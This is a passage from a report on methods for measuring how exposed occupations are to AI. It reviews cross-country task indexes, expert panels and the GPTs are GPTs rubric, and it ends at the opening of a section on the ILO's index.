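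Workers' own accounts of their tasks also become harder to interpret as they adopt AI. A clerk who already leaves the first draft of every letter to a chatbot may no longer mention drafting letters, and the list would then lose one of its most exposed tasks. AI might also lead people to do more of the tasks it helps with, and to mention them more. Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, describe both effects as possible biases in any survey of American workers, but consider them negligible in their own data, which surveyors collected between 2012 and 2023, mostly before ChatGPT. TaskNet, published in late 2026, is more vulnerable to these biases.

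### Whether one list fits every country

O\*NET covers only the United States, and the economist Enghin Atalay and colleagues note that it cannot directly measure how much an occupation varies between local labour markets there. That may matter little for food preparation workers, who perhaps do much the same work in Ann Arbor as in Philadelphia, but more for other occupations. The differences between countries are probably larger. Researchers still apply American scores abroad, partly because few other countries have a database as detailed as O\*NET, as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) observes.

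Lewandowski and colleagues tested how misleading this is by building a measure that can differ between two people with the same job title in different countries. They started from the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, which scores 52 human abilities, such as memorization or static strength, by how closely they relate to ten AI capabilities, such as image recognition and translation. They took data on workers from three surveys that together cover 53 countries and ask similar questions about what people do at work: the OECD's survey of adult skills (PIAAC), the World Bank's STEP survey of low- and middle-income countries, and the China Urban Labor Survey.

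The method has two stages. First, Lewandowski and colleagues took American workers' answers to 18 PIAAC questions, such as how often the worker reads invoices, gives presentations or uses email, and estimated how well they predict the abilities that O\*NET records for each occupation. They kept 35 abilities and chose between three and eight questions for each. Second, they applied the resulting weights to the answers of every worker in every country:

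exposure of worker *i* = (1/Y) × Σⱼ Aⱼ × (Σₙ βⱼₙ × Qₙᵢ).

Here Qₙᵢ is the worker's answer to question *n*, βⱼₙ is the weight of that answer in predicting ability *j*, Aⱼ is the ability's AI exposure (0.84 for memorization, 0.28 for static strength), and Y is the number of abilities relevant to the occupation. In the United States, scores from the 18 questions correlate at 0.91 with the original index across broad occupational groups, and at 0.92 with the task-based scores of Eloundou and colleagues.

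Workers in low-income countries score about 0.8 standard deviations lower on exposure than those in high-income countries, where one standard deviation is the spread among US workers. Lewandowski and colleagues attribute roughly 78 percent of the variation between countries to differences in tasks and 22 percent to differences in which occupations people hold. A study that applies one set of occupation scores everywhere can pick up only the occupational differences. The researchers conclude that earlier studies of this kind, including the ILO's 2023 index, overestimated exposure in low- and middle-income countries. Accounting for tasks made the most difference for managers, professionals and technicians.

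They also found that exposure in high-income countries has risen since the early 2010s, mainly because tasks within occupations changed. A fixed task list would miss these changes even in the country where the list was produced.

The 0.8 gap depends on how one treats computer use. In the table where Lewandowski and colleagues match questions to abilities, how often people use email helps predict 31 of the 35 abilities. Seven of those abilities, including memorization, originality and written comprehension, depend on the same three questions, about presentations, planning one's own activities and email. The measure therefore partly reflects office computer use. Lewandowski and colleagues also report that intensity of information technology explains 24 to 45 percent of the global variation in exposure, more than human capital (17 percent), but some of that relationship is probably built into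 the measure.

AI can read a photographed page of a paper ledger and do the sums, so a clerk who keeps accounts this way has an exposed task even if the employer has no computer. Lewandowski and colleagues' index gives this clerk a low score, which seems right as a forecast of near-term effects but less accurate as a description of the task. An earlier study of Latin America by Gmyrek and others separated the two by starting with occupation scores and then adjusting them for expected access to a computer.

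The STEP survey sampled only towns and cities in 12 countries between 2012 and 2014, so Lewandowski and colleagues left out skilled farm workers in every country. They had no worker survey for another 55 countries, so they predicted exposure there from each country's resources and technology. This brings the total to 108 countries and about 89 percent of world employment. All of the estimates assume that a survey answer predicts the same abilities in every country as it does in the United States.

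The index is good evidence that American scores do not transfer well to poorer countries, but it cannot supply the task lists needed to replace them. Its questions are the same for every occupation, so the answers can show, for example, that Kenyan clerks use email less than Polish ones, but not what they do instead. Lewandowski and colleagues could not rebuild the task-based scores of Eloundou and colleagues from these surveys because most tasks on O\*NET's list belong to a single occupation and general surveys do not cover them.

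## Panels of experts who judge what AI can do

Even with a complete task list, someone has to judge what AI can do with each task. Testing thousands of tasks directly is expensive, so researchers have often asked panels of experts instead. The results depend on who sits on the panel, how the researchers word the question and how they combine the replies.

### Ways of combining judgements

Suppose five experts score, from 0 to 100, how far AI could reconcile an accounting clerk's supplier statements, and answer 20, 60, 70, 70 and 90. If they work independently, the researcher can take the average, 62, or the median, 70. Independent ratings are cheap to collect and the experts can't sway one another, but the researcher doesn't learn why one expert answered 20. That person may know little about recent AI, or may be the only one who knows that clerks settle many discrepancies by telephone.

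The Delphi method lets experts learn from one another's answers. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s for military forecasting. Experts first answer alone and anonymously. A coordinator then sends everyone a summary of the group's answers, often with the reasons behind the extreme ones, and each expert may revise. The rounds continue until the answers change little. Anonymity keeps senior people from dominating and makes it easier for experts to change their minds. However, experts may drift toward the median simply because it is the median, so agreement in the last round is weak evidence that the group is right.

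In a workshop, experts discuss the question openly and try to agree. This is the best way to find out whether they understand the question differently, which often happens when task descriptions are short. The drawback, as with DACUM panels, is that confident speakers have the most influence.

### Frey and Osborne's 70 occupations

The best-known expert exercise in this field began with a workshop at Oxford University's engineering department. To find out which American occupations computers could take over, Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, worked with a group of machine-learning researchers. The group read O\*NET's description and task list for each occupation and labelled the 70 it felt most confident about as 1 (automatable) or 0 (not automatable). An occupation got a 1 only if state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given plenty of data and perhaps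 some simplification of the work. According to Coelli and Borland's *Behind the headline number* (2019), 37 of the 70 got a 1.

A statistical model then extended the labels to other occupations. Frey and Osborne argued that three "bottlenecks" held back automation: perceiving and handling irregular objects, creativity, and social intelligence. They chose nine O\*NET ratings to represent these, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model gave each occupation a probability of being automatable:

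P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x))),

where x stands for the occupation's nine ratings and f(x) is a score that the model learns from the 70 labelled occupations. A score of 0 gives a probability of one half, and higher scores bring it closer to 1. Frey and Osborne applied the model to 702 occupations and classed those with a probability of 0.7 or more as high risk. These accounted for 47 percent of American employment. The two researchers were estimating what technology could do over perhaps a decade or two, and said they made no attempt to predict how many jobs would actually go.

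The 47 percent figure depends heavily on the cut-off and on the original labels. Coelli and Borland get 64 percent with a cut-off of 0.5 and 31 percent with 0.9. They also doubt that the labellers knew the occupations well. The group labelled accountants and auditors fully automatable, although O\*NET's tasks for them include interviewing staff and designing accounting systems. They also object that accountants interpret information, which they thought AI could not do. That objection is weaker now that language models routinely interpret documents, but the objection about the other tasks still holds.

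The group's assumption that plenty of data would be available caused another problem, because collecting information is part of many jobs. Of the 13 nonroutine cognitive occupations that the group labelled automatable, 12 have average or higher O\*NET ratings for getting information.

The model's predictions sometimes contradicted the labels it was trained on. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* points out that restaurant servers were labelled as not automatable, but the model gave them a 94 percent chance of automation. Frey and Osborne hoped that the O\*NET ratings would correct labelling errors, but this hardly looks like a correction. Across all occupations, those needing more manual dexterity also tended to get higher probabilities of automation, although a bottleneck to automation should lower them.

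### How the forecasts turned out

Coelli and Borland compared the probabilities with changes in American employment from 2013 to 2018. On average, an occupation with a probability of 1 grew 6.6 percentage points less than one with a probability of 0. After they accounted for whether the work was routine and whether it was manual or cognitive, the gap shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. The older distinction between routine and nonroutine work therefore predicted employment as well on its own as it did with the expert labels. High-risk occupations as a group still grew by about 7 percent, and one of them, personal care aides, grew from 1.14 million workers to over 2 million.

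Studies covering later years also find slower growth in high-risk jobs, though not a collapse. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, a comparison across countries, reports that employment grew 6 percent in high-risk jobs and 18 percent in low-risk ones over about a decade. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, looked up Frey and Osborne's probabilities for 70 American occupations, a different set from the 70 the workshop group labelled. Between 2019 and 2024, employment fell an average of 3 percent in the high-risk occupations and 6 percent in the moderate-risk ones, and rose 8 percent in the low-risk ones.

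These averages are fragile. The number of people working as models, a high-risk occupation, rose by 131 percent, and without that occupation the high-risk average would be about −6 percent. The period also includes the pandemic, and the sample consists of occupations for which Microsoft's Copilot is either especially useful or hardly useful. Frey and Osborne's probabilities seem to have ranked occupations in roughly the right order, but they were a poor guide to how many jobs would disappear, at least in the first decade.

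### Rating tasks instead of occupations

A later study that Osborne co-wrote avoided some of these problems. Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019), in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, asked 156 experts in machine learning, robotics and related fields to rate how far existing technology could automate individual tasks. Each expert rated the five most important O\*NET tasks for each of five occupations, from 1 (not automatable today) to 4 (completely automatable today), or chose "unsure". The 4,599 ratings covered 70 occupations, with about 13 ratings per task.

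Duckworth and colleagues combined the ratings with a Bayesian method that estimates each expert's reliability from how often they agree with the others. This reduces the influence of careless raters, but it could also reduce the influence of the one expert who knows the job, like the person who answered 20 in the accounting clerk example.

They then trained a model to predict scores for all 2,067 of O\*NET's work activities, which group similar tasks from different occupations. The model came within half a point of the experts' score for 64.5 percent of the activities in the test data. Always guessing the average achieved 57.5 percent, so the model added fairly little. One likely reason is that it describes each task only by the skills, knowledge and abilities of the whole occupation. It therefore describes a lawyer's court appearances and reading of statutes identically until it groups them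 with similar tasks from other occupations.

The model gave sewing the maximum score of 4.00 and teaching humanities at college 1.06, one of the lowest. Programming was among the three skills that lowered an activity's score most. Duckworth and colleagues concluded that their respondents "are relatively safe, or misperceive themselves to be".

The ratings described the technology of 2019, so employment figures from later years cannot test them directly. A direct test would be whether machines could do the highly rated tasks that year, and Duckworth and colleagues left that for future research. They did notice that the model gave a low score to processing customer bills, which software already did.

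### The OECD's occupational tests

The OECD tried a smaller panel with more detailed tasks and more discussion. Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes two exercises from 2022 that used 13 tasks from German and American exams for six occupations, including nursing, cosmetology and metalwork. In July, 12 computer scientists had a week to rate their confidence, from 0 to 100 percent, that AI could carry out each task, and to mark the subtasks it could do alone. A week later they saw the group's results and discussed them for three hours, focusing on the tasks on which they disagreed. This resembles a Delphi round, except that the experts talked openly and Kalamova's averages come from the original survey.

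Average confidence ranged from 10 to 92 percent depending on the task. At least seven of the 12 experts agreed that AI could do four of the tasks and that it could not do five others. The experts also differed in general optimism, with individual averages from 30 to 73 percent. The four robotics specialists were more confident than the other eight, though Kalamova warns against drawing conclusions from such small groups.

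The discussion showed that the experts had made many assumptions. One task was to build a 3D computer model of a part, but the description didn't specify the part. Some experts searched the internet to find out what cosmetologists and nurses do. The experts were also unsure whether to imagine a general-purpose system or one built for the task at great expense.

Tasks with short descriptions mostly got higher ratings. A briefly described manicure averaged 35 percent, while a chemical wave described in detail averaged 19 percent. The manicure may be easier, but a short description may also leave out the difficult parts. This is a concern for most exposure studies, since the typical O\*NET task description is a single sentence.

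For the second exercise, in September, the OECD kept nine of the tasks, added videos, and asked instead about the capabilities each task required, such as fine motor skills or logical reasoning. The capabilities came from a list of 18 by the consultancy McKinsey. The experts rated AI's current level in each capability, then the level a human would need for the task. A capability counted as met if AI's level was at least as high as the level needed.

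The experts liked the idea but struggled to apply it. In the workshop that followed, they criticized the capabilities as vague and the three-level scale as confusing, especially its use of "human-level". Some were unsure whether to rate AI's ability in general or on that particular task, and many answered "don't know". The experts recommended clear thresholds, concrete examples and at least five levels. The OECD decided to look for other uses for the exam tasks and to explore O\*NET's own examples of what each level of a capability means. By contrast, Eloundou and colleagues tried to make ratings consistent in 2023 by giving their annotators a written rubric for whole tasks.

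The OECD has since concentrated on capabilities. It released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025, according to its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*. The OECD developed the indicators with over 50 outside experts. They consist of nine five-level scales covering areas such as creativity and social interaction. The OECD describes them as a beta version, and the ratings reflect AI as of November 2024.

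In 2026 the OECD mapped the nine scales to occupational requirements and calculated the gap between what AI can do and what each occupation needs. A smaller gap means higher exposure. Office and administrative support has the smallest gap, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*.

This spares experts from judging work they have never seen, but it does not solve the problem of combining capabilities. The 2022 panel pointed out that errors build up over a sequence of steps. If AI gets each step of a five-step task right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task correctly only 59 percent of the time.

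### WORKBank

The Stanford SALT Lab's WORKBank database contains ratings of the same tasks by workers and AI experts. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) collected the ratings for *Future of Work with AI Agents* between January and May 2025, covering 844 computer-based O\*NET tasks in 104 occupations. The ratings concern AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step work with software tools.

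The 1,500 workers, recruited online, rated only tasks they said they were familiar with. For each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want an AI system to do it for them completely. They also rated how much they would need to collaborate with AI to do it effectively, on a scale from H1 (the AI works alone) to H5 (it needs continuous human involvement). The 52 AI experts were researchers and engineers. At least two of them rated each task on how far current AI could automate it and how much human involvement it needed.

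The two groups' ratings of automation divide the tasks as follows.

| | Workers' desire for automation: higher | Workers' desire for automation: lower |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts' rating of AI capability: higher** | 43% | 32% |
| **Experts' rating of AI capability: lower** | 13% | 13% |

Experts put about three-quarters of the tasks in the higher-capability group, but their ratings of what was possible correlated only weakly (0.17) with workers' ratings of what they wanted.

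Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for only 26.9 percent of tasks. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5 percent and a lower level for about a quarter. The workers' level was two steps higher for 16.4 percent of tasks, according to the Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents* website.

Shao and colleagues interpret the workers' answers as preferences, but they may be factual judgements, because the question was how much collaboration the task would need. A worker who knows that half of a task consists of calming an angry client has good reason to choose a higher level than an engineer would, while one who has never used a recent AI system may do so out of ignorance. The ratings alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

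Neither the experts' nor the workers' ratings are very consistent. The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.54 for capability and 0.51 for human involvement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers often treat 0.667 as the minimum even for tentative conclusions. Among workers, after Shao and colleagues controlled for personal characteristics and attitudes, only 5 percent of the remaining variation in desire for automation came from differences between tasks. The figure rose to about 40 percent for a subset of 238 tasks, but Shao and colleagues had selected these partly because workers agreed about them.

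### Whose expertise to use

Judging whether AI can do a task requires knowledge of both AI and the task, and few people have both. Frey and Osborne's labellers knew machine learning but apparently not accountancy, and the OECD's computer scientists had to look up cosmetology. Workers know their tasks but may not know what current AI can do. The OECD's 2022 panel suggested pairing an AI expert with a specialist in the work when redesigning tasks, and the same pairing would make sense for rating tasks. The ILO had specialists review workers' ratings. WORKBank has ratings from both groups, but neither had to respond to the other's reasons. A Delphi exercise with both groups on the panel would be a natural next step.

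Even well-informed technologists may be biased. Coelli and Borland suggest, without measuring it, that technology experts naturally expect automation to have large effects, much as surgeons tend to overrate their own treatments. The ratings for sewing are better evidence of bias, since the OECD's panel still considered flexible materials difficult for robots three years later. The OECD's robotics specialists were also more optimistic than their colleagues.

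For work with language and code, experts have more often underestimated what AI could do. In 2013 Frey and Osborne thought computers were unlikely to take over jobs requiring creative or social intelligence in the next decade or two, and they rated software engineers and journalists at low risk of automation. In July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, the OECD's panel considered writing concisely for a particular reader a moderate challenge for AI. Members of the panel later told the project that ChatGPT had closed part of the gap.

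In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), Frey and Osborne asked whether they had underestimated the technology. They accepted that chatbots could now do much that had required social intelligence, but maintained that in-person relationships, original ideas and unstructured physical work remained difficult for AI. They also suggested, wrongly, that language models might already be close to their upper limit.

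Such judgements can go out of date quickly. In the 2019 ratings, programming was one of the skills that protected work most, but by 2025 the experts in Shao and colleagues' study rated most of a computer programmer's tasks as ones that AI could handle alone. Broady and colleagues cite Spotify's announcement in early 2026 that most of its developers only needed to review code written by AI.

Technologists can therefore be too optimistic about machines replacing whole occupations and too pessimistic about how soon AI will write and program well. The second error matters more for scores of exposure to generative AI, because writing and programming are the tasks in question. Expert scores that are a few years old are probably too low for office work.

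Frey and Osborne also point out that rating tasks one by one can understate automation, because machines can replace workers without copying how they do each task. The lamplighter's job disappeared although nobody built a robot to carry a ladder and climb lampposts. A panel asked whether a machine could do each of a lamplighter's tasks would have concluded that the job was safe. The experts in the OECD's exercises similarly noted that redesigning the work around a machine may be easier than building a machine to imitate the worker.

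Panels are also slow to repeat, while AI models change every few months. In May 2026 the Stanford SALT Lab announced JobBench, which uses WORKBank to test AI agents on work that professionals want to delegate. Researchers can rerun such a test on each new model, but someone who knows the job still has to decide what counts as doing it well.

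## Rating every task against a written rubric

The OECD's experts disagreed partly because they imagined different AI systems and weren't sure what level of performance to compare them with. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) defined the assumed system and the standard of success in a written rubric, then used it to score every task in O\*NET. The title is a pun on "generative pre-trained transformer", the type of model that powers OpenAI's ChatGPT, and "general-purpose technology", economists' term for inventions such as the steam engine that spread through the whole economy.

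Economists have reused these scores more than any other measure of exposure to generative AI, and employment studies such as *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) still use them.

### The test and the four classes

Raters judged whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes at equal quality. Quality counted as equal if the recipient of the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.

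Eloundou and colleagues call the 50 percent threshold somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because annotators could apply it easily, and set it high because they expected real time savings to fall short of their estimates. In a sample they labelled themselves, the model could do the core of the work in most of the tasks that passed. Still, a fixed threshold produces odd results, since a task that AI cuts from ten hours to six does not count, while one cut from ten minutes to five counts in full.

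Raters had to assume that the worker had average skill, a laptop, common software and any equipment mentioned in the task. They also had to assume that the model could read and write only text, could handle about 2,000 words of context, and had no information from the past year unless the worker supplied it. These limits largely determine which tasks fall into E1 and which into E2.

| Class | Rule | Example | Reason |
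|---|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | The model cannot halve the time at equal quality | Inspectors and testers: adjust, clean or repair products or equipment | More than half of the task needs hands |
| E1, direct exposure | The model alone can halve the time | Computer research scientists: apply theory to create or use new technology | The model can learn the theory in training, and the worker can describe the problem in text |
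| E2, exposure with software | The model alone may not halve the time, but it is easy to imagine added software that would | Allergists: prescribe medication such as antihistamines | The model can suggest diagnoses and draft prescriptions, but a person must decide |
| E3, exposure with images | The model could do it with a system that views and creates images | Graphic designers: produce sample layouts | The output is an image |

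The E0, E1 and E2 examples come from the rubric. The rubric has no labelled example for E3, so the graphic designer is an illustration. Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 into E2 in all their analyses, and this report does the same from here on.

The classes do not rank tasks by difficulty. In the rubric's examples, adapting the principles of computing to new uses is E1, while booking a restaurant table is E2. A scientist can describe the computing problem to the model in words, but the model needs a connection to a reservation service to book a table.

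### Who rated the tasks

The version of O\*NET that Eloundou and colleagues used had 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. Human annotators rated only some of the tasks directly. Most of their labels were for O\*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", which several occupations can share. The researchers then converted these labels into task scores.

The researchers labelled the activities that clearly required physical work, and contractors labelled the remaining activities and some individual tasks. The contractors had previously reviewed GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 output for OpenAI's alignment work. They knew what language models could do, but they usually did not know which occupation an activity belonged to.

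Giving one label to an activity shared by different occupations caused some errors. Gambling cage workers, who cash cheques for casino customers in person, share the activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions" with online merchants, who e-mail confirmations to buyers, and no single label fits both. Eloundou and colleagues tried several ways of combining the labels and collected new ones for tasks on which people and GPT-4 disagreed significantly.

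An early version of GPT-4 rated every task together with its occupation, using a slightly different rubric. The researchers had adjusted the wording of this rubric to make GPT-4's answers agree better with a sample of their own labels, so GPT-4 was not a fully independent check on the human ratings.

| How the labels count | Human and GPT-4 labels that match | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| E1 only | 80.8% | 0.22 |
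| E1 in full, E2 at half | 65.6% | 0.59 |
| E1 and E2 in full | 82.1% | 0.65 |

Later papers, including *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), usually quote the 66 percent in the middle row, where a match requires the same choice among E0, E1 and E2. The other two rows have almost the same percentage but very different correlations. Human annotators put 15 percent of tasks in E1, and GPT-4 put 14 percent there. Two raters who picked that many tasks at random would match on about 75 percent of labels, because most tasks would be outside E1 for both. The actual agreement on E1, 80.8 percent, is only slightly higher. It implies that both chose E1 for only about 5 percent of tasks, roughly a third of those the human annotators put there.

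When E1 and E2 count as one class, random labelling would produce matches about half the time, so 82 percent agreement is a good result. People and GPT-4 mostly agreed on whether a language model could ever speed up a task, but not on whether it could do so without extra software. Some of this disagreement was probably noise, since GPT-4 chose the same class for only 76 percent of tasks when it used a second version of the rubric.

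Averaging over an occupation's tasks cancels many of these differences, so the two sets of occupation scores are much closer. But agreement between raters is weak evidence of accuracy, since both could share the same mistaken idea of a job. Nobody in the study gave a model the tasks to see how long they took. Eloundou and colleagues do not treat either set of ratings as the truth, and say good labels would need people who do the jobs or know them in depth.

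### Three scores for each occupation

Eloundou and colleagues turn the labels into three scores for each occupation, named after Greek letters:

- α (alpha) = share of E1
- β (beta) = share of E1 + 0.5 × share of E2
- ζ (zeta) = share of E1 + share of E2

Alpha measures direct exposure and is meant as a lower bound. Zeta gives E2 tasks full credit and is an upper bound. Some later studies, such as *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), call it gamma. Beta, the researchers' preferred measure, gives E2 tasks half credit because an employer would have to invest in extra tools to get the benefit.

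Suppose an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks, of which two are E1, three are E2 and five are E0.

- Direct exposure: 2/10 = 0.20
- Beta score: (2 + 0.5 × 3)/10 = 0.35
- Full credit for E2: (2 + 3)/10 = 0.50

Beta gives E2 tasks half credit, so a score of 0.35 does not mean that 35% of an occupation's tasks are exposed. An occupation with seven E2 tasks and three E0 tasks would score 0.35, although a language model on its own could not halve the time for any of them. People often misread the score as a share. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, for example, describes the average as the share of an occupation's tasks "exposed to LLM automation". Exposure also does not imply automation, because the rubric measures time saved, whether or not a person still does the work.

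*GPTs are GPTs* gives O\*NET's core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones in many of its occupation scores. If the two E1 tasks in the example were supplemental and the other eight were core, the three scores would fall to 0.11, 0.28 and 0.44. Eloundou and colleagues also tried weighting tasks by O\*NET's importance ratings, which made little difference overall. They admit that ignoring importance produces some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

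### What the 2023 scores showed

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that a language model alone could halve the time for about 15 percent of tasks in the United States. With software built on top of the model, the share rose to 47 percent in the human ratings and 56 percent in GPT-4's ratings.

Added software makes a much larger difference to the share of workers in highly exposed occupations. In the human ratings, 3 percent of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to the model alone, but up to 49 percent did with added software. The 2024 *Science* version of *GPTs are GPTs* put these shares at 1.8 percent and just over 46 percent of jobs.

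The most quoted findings use the beta score. About 80 percent of workers were in occupations with a score of at least 0.1, and 19 percent were in occupations scoring at least 0.5. Eloundou and colleagues describe the 19 percent as having at least half of their tasks affected, but workers in the ten-task occupation above would not be in that group, even though half of their tasks are E1 or E2. E2 tasks account for about half of the average beta score in the human ratings and 60 percent in GPT-4's.

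In the human ratings, survey researchers had the highest beta score (0.84), followed by writers and authors and by interpreters and translators. GPT-4 rated every task done by mathematicians as E1, which gave them its highest score, 1.00. That rating surely overstated what a model of early 2023 could do. Thirty-four occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and professional athletes, had no exposed tasks under any of the measures.

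Exposure generally rises with pay, although there are many exceptions. The pattern is clearest across O\*NET's five Job Zones, which group occupations by the education, experience and training they require. In each pair of scores below, the first comes from the human ratings and the second from GPT-4.

| Job Zone and usual education | Median income | Direct exposure | Beta score | Full credit for E2 |
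|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: high school diploma, sometimes not required | $30,230 | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.09 / 0.08 |
| 2: high school diploma | $38,215 | 0.07 / 0.12 | 0.16 / 0.20 | 0.24 / 0.27 |
| 3: vocational training or associate's degree | $54,815 | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.26 / 0.32 | 0.41 / 0.51 |
| 4: bachelor's degree | $77,345 | 0.23 / 0.18 | 0.47 / 0.51 | 0.71 / 0.85 |
| 5: master's degree or higher | $81,980 | 0.23 / 0.13 | 0.43 / 0.45 | 0.63 / 0.76 |

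Beta scores peak in Job Zone 4, the second-highest zone. Mouchel and colleagues found a similar pattern when they divided American workers into five equal groups by the median wage of their occupation. On the 2023 scores, 5 percent of the lowest-paid group worked in occupations scoring above 0.5, compared with 41 percent of the second-highest group and 34 percent of the highest.

In GPT-4's ratings, most of this pattern depends on E2. Between Job Zones 2 and 4, direct exposure rises from 0.12 to 0.18, while the full-credit score rises from 0.27 to 0.85. In the human ratings, both scores roughly triple. It was therefore fairly safe to conclude in 2023 that better-paid workers were more exposed, but how much more depended on who rated the tasks and on software that mostly did not exist yet.

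Better-paid work was more exposed, unlike in earlier estimates for machine learning in general. When Eloundou and colleagues controlled for the other measures they compared, their scores were also negatively related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities and to Webb's measure of exposure to robots, because language models can do little physical work.

With other skills held constant, occupations in which programming and writing are important had higher exposure scores, and those that rely on science and critical thinking had lower ones. These associations between occupations are not evidence that a language model cannot reason.

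### Caveats and objections

Eloundou and colleagues did not forecast when employers would adopt language models, and their scores do not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them. They warned that GPT-4's labels changed with the wording of the rubric and the order of the prompt, and that their findings might not apply outside the United States. They also wrote that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if lists of tasks do not represent how people do most of their work.

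Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Exposure Scores* that the scores are sometimes used without these warnings. Policy researchers still use scores based on a model from early 2023 and on American occupations to decide which workers need protection today. Lund and colleagues add that dividing a job into tasks leaves out judgement, trust and the know-how that people cannot put into words. They also point out that O\*NET has no separate category for the data workers, many of them in poorer countries, who label the data that AI companies use to train language models.

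The individual labels also lack supporting evidence. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) object in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* that GPT-4 relied on general impressions to classify tasks, without documents about the work or AI's capabilities and without reasoning that others could check. They would treat old scores as measurements from a particular date and repeat the scoring regularly. They are promoting their own method, but the objection seems right. It also applies to the human labels, since an annotator who has never met a cage worker relies on general impressions too.

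### The software that E2 assumed

The biggest objection to the 2023 scores is that E2 depends on imagined software. By Mouchel and colleagues' count, GPT-4 rated 41.4 percent of tasks E2 or E3 and only 13.5 percent E1, so three-quarters of all exposed tasks depend on imagined tools. Raters only had to find such software "easy to imagine", and the rubric set no date by which it should exist and no limit on its cost, so no observation could prove an E2 label wrong. Raters with more imagination would also find more exposure. Mouchel and colleagues regard the weight given to E2 as a choice that data cannot determine.

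The rubric's examples suggest that E2 also covers tasks with obstacles that software alone would not remove. Booking a restaurant mainly requires a connection to an existing service. But in the example of negotiating contracts, each side would write down its position for a model to reconcile, and many people would have to accept the new tools. In the example of prescribing medication, a doctor must still make the final decision.

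People and GPT-4 also tended to have trouble rating these kinds of task, which require several people to change their habits, are reserved for human judgement by rules or norms, or are already handled by existing technology. The examples seem to put hard cases in E2, so many of doctors' tasks that AI could help with but not take over count as partly exposed. Mouchel and colleagues give general pediatricians' score of 0.48 as an example that may be overstated.

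E2 contains some useful information. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores tasks by how feasible it is to train AI on them through trial and feedback, and its index correlates more closely with the beta and full-credit scores than with direct exposure. However, much of that correlation arises because all the measures give low scores to physical tasks, which are easy to rate.

Some of the software already existed when Eloundou and colleagues wrote. They named Casetext, a legal research service that summarizes cases for lawyers, and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. Since then, companies have built much of what the rubric listed under E2:

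- **Long documents.** The 2,000-word limit is long gone, and ordinary chatbots can summarize entire reports.
- **Recent facts from the internet.** In the 2026 version of the rubric that Mouchel and colleagues use, a standard chatbot can browse the web and work in office software with the worker's permission. Tasks that need only these abilities now belong in E1.
- **An organization's own data.** OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* describes customized versions of ChatGPT that developers can connect to databases and e-mail. According to OpenAI's *Custom GPTs* (2025), anyone can now create one for a specific task, and add files or connect tools.
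- **Images.** Chatbots can now read scanned pages and create pictures, which the rubric treated as a separate system under E3.

One of OpenAI's training examples closely resembles the hypothetical software in the rubric. The user asks ChatGPT to write a weekly project update from a company's files and its messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, then send a private summary of the three most important points. The example shows that such software exists, but it is a vendor's demonstration, not evidence that the task takes half the time, especially since the user must still check the result.

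Mouchel and colleagues' 2026 rubric still reserves E2 for tasks that need, for example, reliable access to a company's internal databases, monitoring over long periods, or compliance with strict rules. An accounting clerk could probably ask a chatbot to compare two exported statements today, but matching payments inside the employer's accounting system would still require a custom connection.

The 2023 beta score is now too low for tasks such as summarizing long documents or finding recent facts, because it gives them half credit where the same rubric would give full credit today. New software has not removed the obstacle to negotiating contracts or prescribing medication, and half credit for those tasks is as debatable as it was in 2023. Researchers cannot correct the old scores by moving some E2 tasks to E1, because the E2 label does not record which obstacle the rater had in mind. They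 have to rate the tasks again, as several groups have done with newer models.

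## The International Labour Organization's index: worker survey, expert review and group discussion

The ILO scored tasks in August 2023 and again in May 2025, both times by how far generative AI could do them without a human operator. It changed its method almost completely between the two. The 2023 scores came from GPT-4 alone, while the 2025 scores drew on input from Polish workers, labour-market specialists, two newer language models and the study's authors.

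### The 2023 index

Gmyrek and two colleagues at the ILO started from the tasks in ISCO-08, which lists 4 to 14 for each occupation. They first tested GPT-4 on the classification by asking it to define every occupation and state the required skill level. Its answers largely agreed with the official documentation. They then used a program to send the model about 25,000 queries covering definitions, job titles, tasks and countries' income groups.

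They also had GPT-4 write ten typical tasks for each of the 436 occupations, 4,360 in all, and compared the resulting scores with those for the official tasks. ISCO-08 was probably in GPT-4's training data, and they hoped that asking for exactly ten tasks would keep it from reproducing the official list. Having the same number of tasks for each occupation also makes the averages easier to compare. But this was a weak test of the task list, since the same model wrote and scored the tasks, and any error in how it represented a job would affect both the tasks and the scores.

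The researchers checked GPT-4's scores only at the end, when they read its written justifications and reviewed groups of similar tasks that had scored above 0.8. Clerical work was the only broad occupational group rated highly exposed.

### Why the ILO brought in people

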